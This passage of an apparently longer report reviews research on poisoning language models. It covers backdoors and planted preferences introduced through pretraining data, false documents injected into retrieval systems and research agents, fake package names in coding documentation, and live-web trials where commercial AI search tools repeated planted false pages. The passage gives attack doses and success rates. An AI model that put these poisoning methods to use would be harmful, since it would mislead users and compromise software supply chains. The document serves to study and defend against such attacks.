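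The gibberish results in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* are consistent with this. That attack was clearly effective when poisoned text made up at least 0.001% of the training data (a million tokens), and the next lower dose was 100,000 tokens. The attack by Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, and succeeded with 420,000 tokens. Both thresholds therefore fall between 100,000 and a million tokens, although the two papers used different models and documents.

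None of these results show how many poisoned documents it would take to plant a false fact. The pretraining experiments used simple triggers, and the planted behaviour was either gibberish or a change of language. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

The researchers also didn't test whether the 250-document backdoor outlasts post-training. They did test the language switch, and further training reduced its success rate to almost zero. But that training taught the model to answer German questions in English, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't deliberately choose training data to counter it. The gibberish backdoor in the earlier paper did outlast ordinary post-training, so the 250-document version might too.

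Document length also matters for an attacker who relies on comments. Graf and colleagues planted comments of only about 50 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the tokens in the poison that Souly and colleagues used. Neither paper tested whether the number of documents or the number of tokens decides the outcome. If the number of tokens does, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the finished collection and must post on over 200,000 pages with comments instead of 6,300.

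### A preference between two brands

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to what an ordinary manipulator would want. They planted a preference for one company over its rival that needed no trigger, using three pairs: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the chosen company, then used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

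Researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations.

The score comes from comparing two versions of the same answer, such as "Boeing is more reliable than Airbus" and the same sentence with the names swapped. The researchers computed which version the model gave a higher probability and averaged the results over the test questions. A score of 50% means no overall preference, and 100% means that the version favouring the attacker's choice always had the higher probability. The score doesn't measure how often an assistant would recommend Boeing in answer to an open question.

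The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% before post-training. With a poisoned share of 0.001% it scored 63.7%, a shift of 11.2 points. After post-training, the poisoned model was only 2.3 points above the clean one. The table gives these shifts, in percentage points, for the lowest and highest shares:

| Model size | 0.001%, before post-training | 0.001%, after | 0.1%, before post-training | 0.1%, after |
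|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, poisoning 0.001% of the training data appears to work better on larger models, but those models also trained on more poisoned tokens. All the models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.001% was 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At 0.1%, where even the smallest model trained on 2.6 million poisoned tokens, size made almost no difference.

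After post-training, the trend reversed. At a poison share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in the largest models is close to the limit of what the test can detect. Each score comes from 20 test questions for each of three pairs. At 1.3 billion parameters, a hundred times as much poison raised the remaining shift only from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

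Most of these results come from poison written as a chat, with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a filter could easily find. The researchers therefore repeated the test at 0.1% with the labels "Q" and "A", and again with no labels. Before post-training, all three formats worked about equally well, with shifts of 18 to 19 points in the largest model. After post-training, that model's shift was 2.6 points for the chat labels and 2.2 for "Q" and "A", while unlabelled text had no effect (−0.3 points).

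The unlabelled format is the most relevant to a wiki or a manual, where nobody writes in chat format. In the smallest models, it left a shift of 9.0 points after post-training, slightly more than the chat labels did. Text on an ordinary page can therefore change a preference, but in these experiments the change didn't last in the largest models tested. Even those were smaller than real assistants, and commercial post-training is much longer than the fine-tuning Graf and colleagues used.

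### Does a constant count also work for beliefs?

Graf and colleagues varied the share, but their results can also help to test the count. Some of their smaller models read about as many poisoned tokens as a larger model that had a tenth of the share. If the count decides the outcome, the two models in each row below should have shifted by about the same amount:

| Models compared | Poisoned tokens | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
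|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million and 709 million | 260,000 and 284,000 | +9.5 and +11.1 | +5.5 and +1.5 |
| 150 million and 1.3 billion | 600,000 and 520,000 | +16.0 and +11.2 | +5.3 and +2.3 |
| 65 million and 709 million | 2.6 million and 2.8 million | +18.6 and +17.6 | +7.4 and +2.7 |
| 150 million and 1.3 billion | 6.0 million and 5.2 million | +20.1 and +18.7 | +5.6 and +3.3 |

Before post-training, three of the four rows fit a near-constant count quite well, even though the larger models had trained on about ten times as much clean text. After post-training none do, because the larger model always kept less of the preference. The comparison is rough, since it covers only three pairs of companies and the score seems to level off at about 20 points. Still, it suggests that a constant count could plant a preference during pretraining, and that the larger models then lose more of it in post-training.

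A preference between Boeing and Airbus may be unusually easy to plant, because the clean models scored close to 50% and there was no strong preference for the poison to overcome. But for a fact that many pages state correctly, the idealised model gives the false answer a probability of 50% only when there are as many false pages as true ones. The number of true pages usually grows with the collection, so the number of false pages needed would also grow, in proportion to the text on that subject.

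The number of true pages is zero for a backdoor and three for the Veldane's seal. That three would stay about the same in a collection ten times larger, since nobody is writing new pages about the pump. A data void should therefore behave more like a backdoor than like a well-known fact. But real models need repetition to learn a fact, and after training on six false pages and three true ones, a model may not have learned either figure. The pump edit could then fail in training because the subject is so obscure. None of the four main experiments tested a fact like this.

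*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often a false fact must be repeated before a model prefers it. The study continued the training of eight existing models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on text that named the wrong capital for certain countries. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. After 500, two of the smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. It therefore took hundreds of false statements to overturn a familiar fact reliably, even when they were concentrated at the end of training.

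The false capitals had much less effect when the models had to use them. Tian and Rizoiu had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule then used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of models trained on the true capitals. For the 48-billion-parameter model, the difference was 3.8 points. Scores like Graf and colleagues' resemble the direct comparison, so they may overstate how much a planted belief affects an assistant's other work.

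But testing only for the planted fact can miss other damage. In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu gave a model extra training on text that included real Facebook posts, which falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The poison was 100 passages, or 1.76% of the tokens in the extra training. In 15 of 36 answers, the poisoned models claimed that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the posts' figure of 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

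A general benchmark did not reveal the poisoning here either. One 9-billion-parameter model lost 4.4 points on a broad test of knowledge after training on false statements about capitals, but it lost almost as much after training on true ones. The 0.3-point difference could be due to chance.

Two other experiments from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they also show that the number needed isn't always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in an AI agent, a model that can operate software. The model had 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often produced it, and adding clean data didn't prevent this.

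Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful agent action during pretraining instead. They used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to make a model produce gibberish, but the action appeared on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single run, and another run with a larger dose gave 0.8%.

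At a share of 0.1%, their results contradict the trend Graf and colleagues found. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and it was stronger in larger models. With one type of trigger, its success rate after these stages was 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the difference wasn't due to the larger ones getting more poison. Documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose also worked much better than imitation chats, so poison doesn't need chat labels to survive post-training.

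The difference may come from the attacker's goal. Clean post-training conversations never contain the trigger, so they do little to change the response to it, but their many ordinary questions and balanced answers could weaken a preference between two brands. The poison also differed. Hu and colleagues used a large and varied set of documents, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short answers for each pair. Nobody has yet tested this by planting a false fact through varied prose in models of several sizes and measuring it after full post-training. The largest model these researchers poisoned from the start of pretraining had 13 billion parameters.

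### The four main experiments compared

All shares in this table are shares of training tokens.

| Experiment | Goal | Models and training text | Poisoned share | Poison count | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Three backdoors and belief manipulation | 604 million to 7 billion parameters; 100 billion tokens | 0.1%; lower only for gibberish | 100 million tokens at 0.1% | Beliefs and two backdoors lasted at 0.1%; gibberish also lasted at 0.001% |
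| Alber and colleagues | False medical claims | Models trained on The Pile | Down to 0.001% | Estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model: 40,000 articles | Instruction tuning didn't repair the models |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion parameters; up to 260 billion tokens | 0.0035% for the smallest model, 0.00016% for the largest | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens | Not tested for gibberish; a language-switching backdoor almost disappeared after training aimed against it |
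| Graf and colleagues | Preference between two brands | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters; about 40 tokens per parameter | 0.001% to 0.1% | 520,000 tokens for the largest model at 0.001% | 2.3 of 11.2 points remained in the largest model at 0.001% |

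## Estimating how little poisoned text changes an assistant that searches

An assistant that searches can give the farmer the wrong seal life even if its model never trained on the false page. The training experiments needed hundreds of poisoned documents because the model had to learn the false claim, whereas a model that searches only has to read it. Many assistants read just five or ten passages before they answer, so one false page may be most of what the model reads about an obscure pump.

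The attack works only if the search returns the poisoned text and the model then uses it. The chance of a poisoned answer is therefore a product:

P(false claim in the answer) = P(exposure) × P(model uses the text, given exposure)

Exposure means that the search returned the poisoned text to the assistant. It is easy to overestimate because a false page can be in the index but never appear in the search results. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) points out that a page can also appear in the results without the poisoned passage.

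### Five poisoned texts for every question

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set out these two conditions and gave the early demonstration that later papers still use as a baseline. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the research term for answering with the help of retrieval. The experiments used three public sets of questions, each with its own collection of 2.7 million to 8.8 million short texts. A program converts the question and every text into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning. The model then receives the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's, five of them in the main experiment.

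The researchers used 100 questions from each of the three sets. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and added five poisoned texts to the collection. Part of each text resembled the question, so that the search would return the text, and the rest stated the wrong answer as fact. With PaLM 2, a Google model, the assistant gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets.

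The model read only five texts for each question, and in that question set 96% of them were poisoned. Five texts out of 2.7 million is only about 0.0002% of the collection, but that figure makes the attack look more efficient than it was. The experiment mostly tested whether a model repeats a claim that appears in nearly all of its sources. When the researchers let the model read more than five texts, more of them were clean and the attack succeeded less often.

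The comparisons in the same paper are more informative, because they remove one condition at a time. These are the results for the collection of 2.7 million texts:

| What each of the five added texts contained | Poisoned share of retrieved texts | Chosen wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part that resembles the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only the false claim | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

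The middle row is closest to the pump edit, since whoever changed 400 to 4,000 probably didn't consider how a search ranks text. Plain false claims still worked on more than two thirds of the questions, and on 57% and 100% of those in the other two sets.

Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the collection. They justified this for Wikipedia by citing the 6.5% estimate for timed edits, but the assumption is much harder to defend for a company's private files. They also built a chatbot on a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia, where the attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions. The attacker also knew each question in advance, but success fell only to 87%, 93% and 79% when GPT-4 reworded the questions before the search.

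The attack succeeded less often against an assistant that could search repeatedly. It worked on 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions against a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and searching.

### Thirteen words on one page

An attacker on the live web has no fixed collection to add texts to and does not control the search engine. A research agent also writes its own search queries, which differ from run to run. Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoning can work under these conditions, using 176 questions on 11 topics such as antivirus software, dating apps and how to cancel an internet contract. They chose topics that people discuss on forums and that a manipulator could profit from, so the results do not represent questions in general.

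The researchers ran the questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. They placed software between the agent and the search engine rather than editing real pages. When a search returned a chosen page, the software added a short text promoting an invented product or business. Otherwise, the agent saw the normal results. In the main test, the software added about 13 words to the end of a search snippet, which typically has about 25.

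The attack depends on the same page coming up for many differently worded questions. The paper's measure of this is recurrence:

recurrence of a page = questions on the topic for which the search returned the page ÷ all questions on the topic

In one group of 11 product-comparison questions, OmniThink's searches returned the same YouTube video for every question, a recurrence of 100%. With each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for two or more questions. Anyone who runs an assistant can calculate recurrence from its search logs, and high-recurrence pages that strangers can edit deserve attention first.

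Recurrence only measures how often a page comes up, so the researchers counted exposure and its effects separately. When they poisoned one page per topic, Co-STORM received the added text in 60.6% of runs. Of the reports it wrote in those runs, 50.6% mentioned the invented name. The share of all reports that mentioned it was therefore 0.606 × 0.506, or 30.7%. The same calculation works for the other two agents:

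| Agent | Exposure | Reports that mention the name, given exposure | All reports that mention the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract says 38–51% of reports cite the poisoned text, but in the tables those figures are the share of reports that mention the invented name, among runs exposed to the poisoned page. Across all reports, 22–37% mentioned the name and 34–61% cited the page. A report can cite the page for something else without mentioning the name. Co-STORM, for example, cited the page in every run where the search returned it, because it stores every snippet it receives, but only about half of those reports repeated the promotion.

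OmniThink resisted poisoning best. For each part of a report, it keeps only the three pieces of retrieved text most similar to that part's subject, which often leaves out the poisoned text.

On one topic, the researchers varied the length of the added text. Eight words got the invented name into 15–43% of the exposed reports, depending on the agent. With a single sentence of about 20 words, Co-STORM mentioned the name every time and STORM 89% of the time, while OmniThink didn't exceed 50% at any length.

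### Full pages, and topics that resisted

Thirteen words can be a third of a snippet, so the result might depend on the agents reading so little of each page. The researchers therefore repeated the test with complete Reddit threads, which had a median length of about 1,000 words, and put about 130 poisoned words at the very end. They did this for three pages per topic, not for a whole section of Reddit as the abstract implies. The table gives the range across the three agents:

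| Poisoned text | Poisoned share of all retrieved text | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 words in the snippet of one page | 0.1–3.1% | 57–76% | 38–51% | 22–37% |
| 13 words in the snippets of three pages | 0.1–3.1% | 66–88% | 42–62% | 33–46% |
| 130 words at the end of three full pages | 0.5–3.9% | 36–76% | 30–53% | 18–31% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because both have three poisoned pages. Surrounding the poison with a whole thread lowered each agent's mention rate, given exposure, by 9 to 12 points. That is modest protection, considering that more than 96% of what the agents retrieved was clean.

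Results varied far more by topic than by agent. Exposed reports mentioned the invented company 45–100% of the time when the topic was alternatives to a well-known roadside assistance service. The range was 0–30% for cryptocurrency investments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a new roadside service fits naturally among the alternatives, whereas a model is more likely to discount an unknown cryptocurrency. These percentages are rough because each topic had only about 16 questions, and fewer led to exposure.

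Poisoning failed on other topics because the searches never returned the poisoned page. No agent's search returned it for the questions about weight-loss supplements. Those questions brought up almost no recurring user-written pages, probably because health authorities' websites dominate the results. OmniThink also never received the poisoned page for product comparisons, although its earlier searches had returned the same video for all 11 of those questions. High recurrence in one set of runs therefore doesn't guarantee exposure in the next.

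After moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts of this kind, the researchers ran a second supplement test. They collected 460 questions from such forums and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that does not exist. The search returned the poisoned text for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 of those 99 reports (46.5%) mentioned the compound, which is 10% of all the questions. The researchers had kept only questions about substances with little or no authoritative evidence. These data voids may be why the search returned forum pages here and not for ordinary weight-loss products.

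### How far the results carry over to other assistants

In all of these tests, the attacker wanted to add a name to a report, which is easier than replacing a correct answer. When the researchers asked Co-STORM about Mexican restaurants near Austin, it recommended the fictitious Sol Azteca alongside several real ones. A reader who picks one of the real restaurants is unaffected. The farmer, however, needs a single number, so a false figure either replaces the true one or visibly conflicts with it.

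The tests also assumed that the edit was still online and that the search engine had already indexed it, so a complete estimate needs a third factor to account for this. If moderation and indexing delays meant that the poisoned text was in the index on only one day in ten, Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 3% averaged over the whole period. However, the researchers put the poison at the end of each text, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, so a better position could raise the rate.

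All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A stronger model might weigh its sources better. Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial research agents without publishing false text on the live web, so they only counted what those agents cited for the same 176 questions. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157) but 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research (3 of 748).

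This large difference suggests that an attacker would find it much harder to reach OpenAI's agent through a forum, but it doesn't prove it, because an agent can be influenced by a page it reads but doesn't cite. Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract in answers to 19 different questions, so it does use the kind of recurring pages the attack needs.

### One false document among true ones

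In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, poisoned texts made up nearly everything the assistant retrieved. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one poisoned text per question, surrounded by true ones. To make up for the smaller number, the text in its attack, CorruptRAG, also claims that sources with the correct answer are out of date.

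Even the original attack rarely needed more than one of its five texts to persuade the assistant. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined 92 cases in which PoisonedRAG texts had produced the false answer, and in 91 of them at least one of the texts was enough by itself. The other four probably helped mainly by taking up space that clean texts would have filled.

The most careful test of a single document comes from Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*. Korn took 921 questions for which the search already returned a passage with the right answer among its top ten, so the truth was always available. One poisoned document then joined a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Four assistants answered the questions, all using the same model, GPT-5-mini:

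- The simple assistant searches once, reads ten passages and answers.
- The agent can search again with different words before it answers.
- The debating assistant gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model, and the copies argue until they agree or run out of rounds.
- The recursive assistant collects every passage from all the Wikipedia articles that the search found, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes small programs to compare them.

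Korn tried both a plain false passage, written like an ordinary encyclopedia entry, and a CorruptRAG text. The table covers only questions that the assistant answered correctly without poison, and gives the share for which it then gave the false answer:

| Assistant | Plain false passage | Plain false passage, given exposure | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.7% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 9.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
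| Debating | 28.0% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The product formula works here too. The search returned the plain passage to the simple assistant for about 61.5% of the questions, and 0.615 × 0.493 is 30.3%, close to the measured 30.7%. It returned CorruptRAG texts, which are written to match the question, almost every time.

To find out how much of CorruptRAG's advantage came from better retrieval, Korn looked at the questions for which the search had returned both kinds of text, where any difference must come from their content. For the simple assistant, CorruptRAG's advantage across all questions was 50.2 points, of which 32.2 came from content and 18.0 from retrieval. For the agent, content accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points. Attacking the credibility of other sources therefore helped the attacker more than ranking higher in the search.

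The agent's low figure for plain false passages is encouraging because ordinary mistakes and crude vandalism usually take this form. Korn attributes the low figure to the agent's chance to search again and find several passages that agree. But a second search about the Veldane would probably return the same manual, or a site that copied it. The agent's advantage depends on the true answer being common, so it should shrink in a data void.

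The recursive assistant did best against the crafted text, but Korn could not tell whether it reasons better or has 2,600 clean passages to outweigh one false one. It took a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, compared with 6.4 for the simple assistant and 11.0 for the agent. The debating assistant's results are harder to interpret because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without poisoned text.

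Two features of Korn's test suggest that the pump is more exposed than these figures imply. GPT-5-mini had probably learned many of the answers in training, since Wikipedia contains them, whereas it would have learned little or nothing about the Veldane. Questions with short answers were also the most likely to fool all four assistants. Those answers had a median length of 15 characters, and "4,000 hours" has 11.

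The experiments by Korn, by Zou and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues are also a limited guide to wikis, because in all of them the attacker left the true text in place. A wiki edit replaces the true text, so the model receives only the false version unless the search finds the true one on another page.

### What the attacks of late 2026 added

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a new single-document attack with four older ones, and the new attack matched or beat the best of them in every test. Its document presents the false answer as a recent correction to something that used to be true, and attributes the correction to invented authorities. With four models of 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86–91% of questions in one set, 74–80% in another and 61–63% in a third. The older PoisonedRAG attack, when limited to one document, succeeded on 22–46%.

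These figures should be discounted heavily. In the question set with the highest rates, the collection held only 115 to 127 clean passages. The researchers added one poisoned document for each of the 100 questions, so poisoned text made up nearly half of the collection and nearly half of what the models read. Most of the poisoned text they read was about other questions, but it still displaced clean passages. The set with 9,139 clean passages had the lowest rates, but the sets differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that clean text was the reason. Each figure also comes from a single run.

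A more robust result in the paper is that ToxicRAG texts succeeded about two to three times as often as PoisonedRAG texts, even though the search ranked a ToxicRAG text first for only 47% of the questions in that first set and a PoisonedRAG text first for 90%. This agrees with Korn's finding that content matters more than rank once the model receives the text.

An attacker may not need to write anything false. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes tests in which search agents receive true documents that answer a slightly different question. Suppose the manufacturer also made a larger pump whose seal does last 4,000 hours. A well-placed, accurate page about that pump could lead an assistant to give the farmer the same wrong number, and someone checking the page's facts would find no errors.

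Search systems have changed as well. Many now include a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and decides which ones the assistant will receive. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained a reranker on 1,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of attacks. The search fetched 100 candidates for each question and the reranker passed on five. In each test the attacker had added five poisoned documents per question, and the table gives the share of questions that received the false answer:

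| Attack | Without a reranker | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Plain false text | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, tuned on the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The reranker nearly eliminated the crudest attack. Yang and colleagues explain that older attacks insert text resembling the question into a passage where it doesn't belong, and a model that reads the whole passage detects the mismatch. They also added the question to every candidate before reranking, so copying it no longer gave poisoned texts an advantage.

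Among the older attacks, plain false text lost the least, about nine points, because it contains nothing artificial for a reranker to detect. A reranker checks whether a passage answers the question, which the altered pump manual does very well.

The new attack in the last two rows consists of coherent paragraphs written to suit a reranker. In the tuned version, the researchers also changed about 1% of the characters, using a copy of the reranker to find changes that raised the score. With one poisoned document instead of five, the tuned version still succeeded on 58.6% of the questions in this set and 31.6% in another. The models were again small, and the one in the table answered only 33.4% of the questions correctly before any poisoning. No experiment described here used the most capable models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of how the parts of a search system affect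 an attack than of how often today's leading assistants would fail.

### Poisoned manuals and coding assistants

Vendor documentation is a natural target because people expect it to be correct, and programmers now often get it through an assistant. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) is a controlled study of an attack on such documentation. Most programs start by importing packages, which are ready-made code that other people have published. The attack changes the documentation so that the assistant suggests a package name chosen by the attacker instead of the genuine one. If the attacker has published malicious code under that name, a programmer who follows the suggestion installs it.

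The researchers built databases of code samples in Python, Rust and JavaScript, then poisoned documents about particular packages. They prepared the attack with 80% of a set of real programming questions and tested it on the other 20%, so the attacker never saw the test questions. The model received ten documents with each question. An attack counted as successful only if the fake name appeared in the import statement of the finished code.

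| Genuine package | Poisoned documents among the ten | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | 7.4 | 67.7% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| pandas (Python) | 6.9 | 36.0% | 38.4% | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| requests (Python) | 5.3 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust) | 9.4 | 63.3% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 95.9% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | 1.7 | 10.3% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 5.1% |

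The paper's abstract mentions success rates of over 50% for popular packages such as matplotlib. GPT-4o-mini reached that rate, but the larger GPT-4o imported the fake matplotlib less than 10% of the time. No model was safest for every package. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never imported the fake version of requests but almost always imported the fake version of scraper. Some tests were very small. The results for requests are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that test used only eight questions.

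Some of the variation comes from how many of the retrieved documents were poisoned. For JavaScript, only about two of the ten were, and success rates were low for every model. But even a fake name containing the word "malware" got into the code 20–53% of the time, depending on the model. The documentation evidently influenced the models more than the obvious warning in the name.

As with PoisonedRAG, the poisoned share of the database is a poor guide to the attacker's effort. In the matplotlib test, Ye and colleagues poisoned only 0.15% of the database, but most of the ten documents the search returned were poisoned. When they reduced the number of poisoned documents, the attack on DeepSeek-V3 began to have an effect once poison exceeded 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole database. Poisoned documents compete for those ten places with the other documents on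 the same subject. A widely used package has many of these, while the Veldane may have only its manual.

The full attack also includes strings of odd characters that raise a document's rank in one search system. They worked less well with three other search models, where the success rate for pandas on GPT-4o-mini was 30.2%, 15.1% and 1.2%, down from 36.0%. A maintainer who reviews proposed changes might also question the characters.

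A simpler version, with no such strings and only one plain recommendation in a code comment, is closer to what an ordinary contributor could get accepted. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 19.4% of the time for matplotlib and between 0% and 29.4% across the 12 fake names in the comparison. Poisoned documentation had no statistically significant effect on the quality of the rest of the code in the three packages the researchers checked, so the rest of the code would give a programmer no reason to be suspicious.

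Ye and colleagues also show examples of the attack working on two commercial coding assistants, Copilot and Cursor, but they did not measure how often it works. Those assistants mostly read files from the programmer's own project, so the poisoned manual would first have to be in that project.

False documentation can also directly present bad code as safe. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) pairs code that contains a security flaw with comments stating that the flaw has been dealt with. The comments help the search match the sample to questions about secure programming, then make the code appear safe to copy when the model reads it.

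In principle, a coding assistant can discover this kind of lie by reading the code. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that look for security weaknesses, therefore used false claims that an agent cannot check against the code it has, such as how an outside component behaves. Each false write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce, and one was enough to influence any agent that retrieved it. An assistant also cannot check the seal life of a pump, because nothing else in the manual would show that the figure should be 400.

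## What happened when false pages met live AI search tools

Most of the retrieval experiments described so far added false text to a private collection or to search results before the assistant received them. In 2026, two research teams published false pages on the real web and asked commercial assistants about them. These trials give the strongest evidence because the researchers knew what they had posted and when, and had checked beforehand that the assistants didn't already repeat the false claims. Scams and influence campaigns are weaker evidence because outsiders usually see only some of the answers, and single hoaxes are weaker still.

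### An invented concept cited within a week

In April 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues published articles on three subjects for their study, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). The first was a made-up engineering method, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced bubble formation in fuel tanks by 94.7%. The second was a split keyboard that doesn't exist. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added an invented statistic. They posted one article per subject on nine sites where the public can post, including Medium, YouTube and several Chinese platforms. For the next week, they asked ten assistants the same questions every day.

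Eight of the ten cited the invented concept within seven days. Doubao, a Chinese assistant made by ByteDance, did so within a day, while ChatGPT took between three and five. The table counts answers from the day on which each assistant first cited one of the articles:

| Assistant | Answers counted | Cited an article | Repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Doubao | 35 | 30 | 23 |
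| Wenxin | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Kimi | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The two remaining assistants, DeepSeek and Qwen, never cited it.

An assistant can cite a false article without passing on the falsehood. Perplexity linked to the articles 13 times without repeating any of the made-up names and numbers the researchers included as tracers. Doubao and Grok repeated them in more than half of their answers. The counts don't separate answers that endorsed the protocol from those that mentioned it with a warning.

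Starting the count at the first citation makes the attack look more effective than it was over the whole week. Across all three subjects and seven days, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. If the answers were divided evenly among the subjects, the citation rate was about 39% for the protocol, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the debate about programmers.

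### Why the other topics seemed to fail

The trade publication Search Engine Journal covered the paper on 19 October. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four English-web tools had cited the concept and that the other topics mostly hadn't been picked up. This is accurate for those four tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) in the first test, where none cited the keyboard and only Perplexity cited an article about programmers. Among all ten assistants, three cited the keyboard and three cited an article about programmers.

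The most likely reason is competition from other pages. Only the researchers had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so a search for it could return little else, while a search about AI and programmers returns many other pages. The keyboard was also fictitious, but shoppers' questions about which keyboard suits a certain use and whether to buy it can be answered from pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues caution that the subject, the competition and the type of question all changed together, so they can't tell from this test which mattered most.

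Most topics had failed in the earlier test, but most succeeded when the researchers ran a larger one. They invented ten more things, including a snack shop, a television programme and a bookstore, and posted about each on the three sites that had worked best. Nine of the ten were picked up by at least one assistant. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail. The tenth, a scented storage box, failed completely, apparently because the assistants misread its name as something else. Each successful topic was cited by three to eight of the ten assistants, and DeepSeek cited none.

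Where a post appeared also mattered. The researchers wrote two matching articles about each of five obscure travel destinations, and posted one on a site that assistants often cite and the other on a site that assistants rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to be cited or to have an invented detail appear in an answer. Even 40 articles on a WordPress blog that the researchers hosted themselves brought no citation within a week.

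A site can be cited often and still be fairly easy to post on. Of the 22 publishing platforms the researchers tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. Reddit was harder than most, because its communities require a posting history and are strict about deleting posts.

People can also pay a service to post false claims for them. The researchers paid a marketing service $14 to promote a fictitious imaging technique. Within 28 minutes it had published 13 posts on five sites, and within another hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated the invented details. This was a single purchase, and it reached one assistant.

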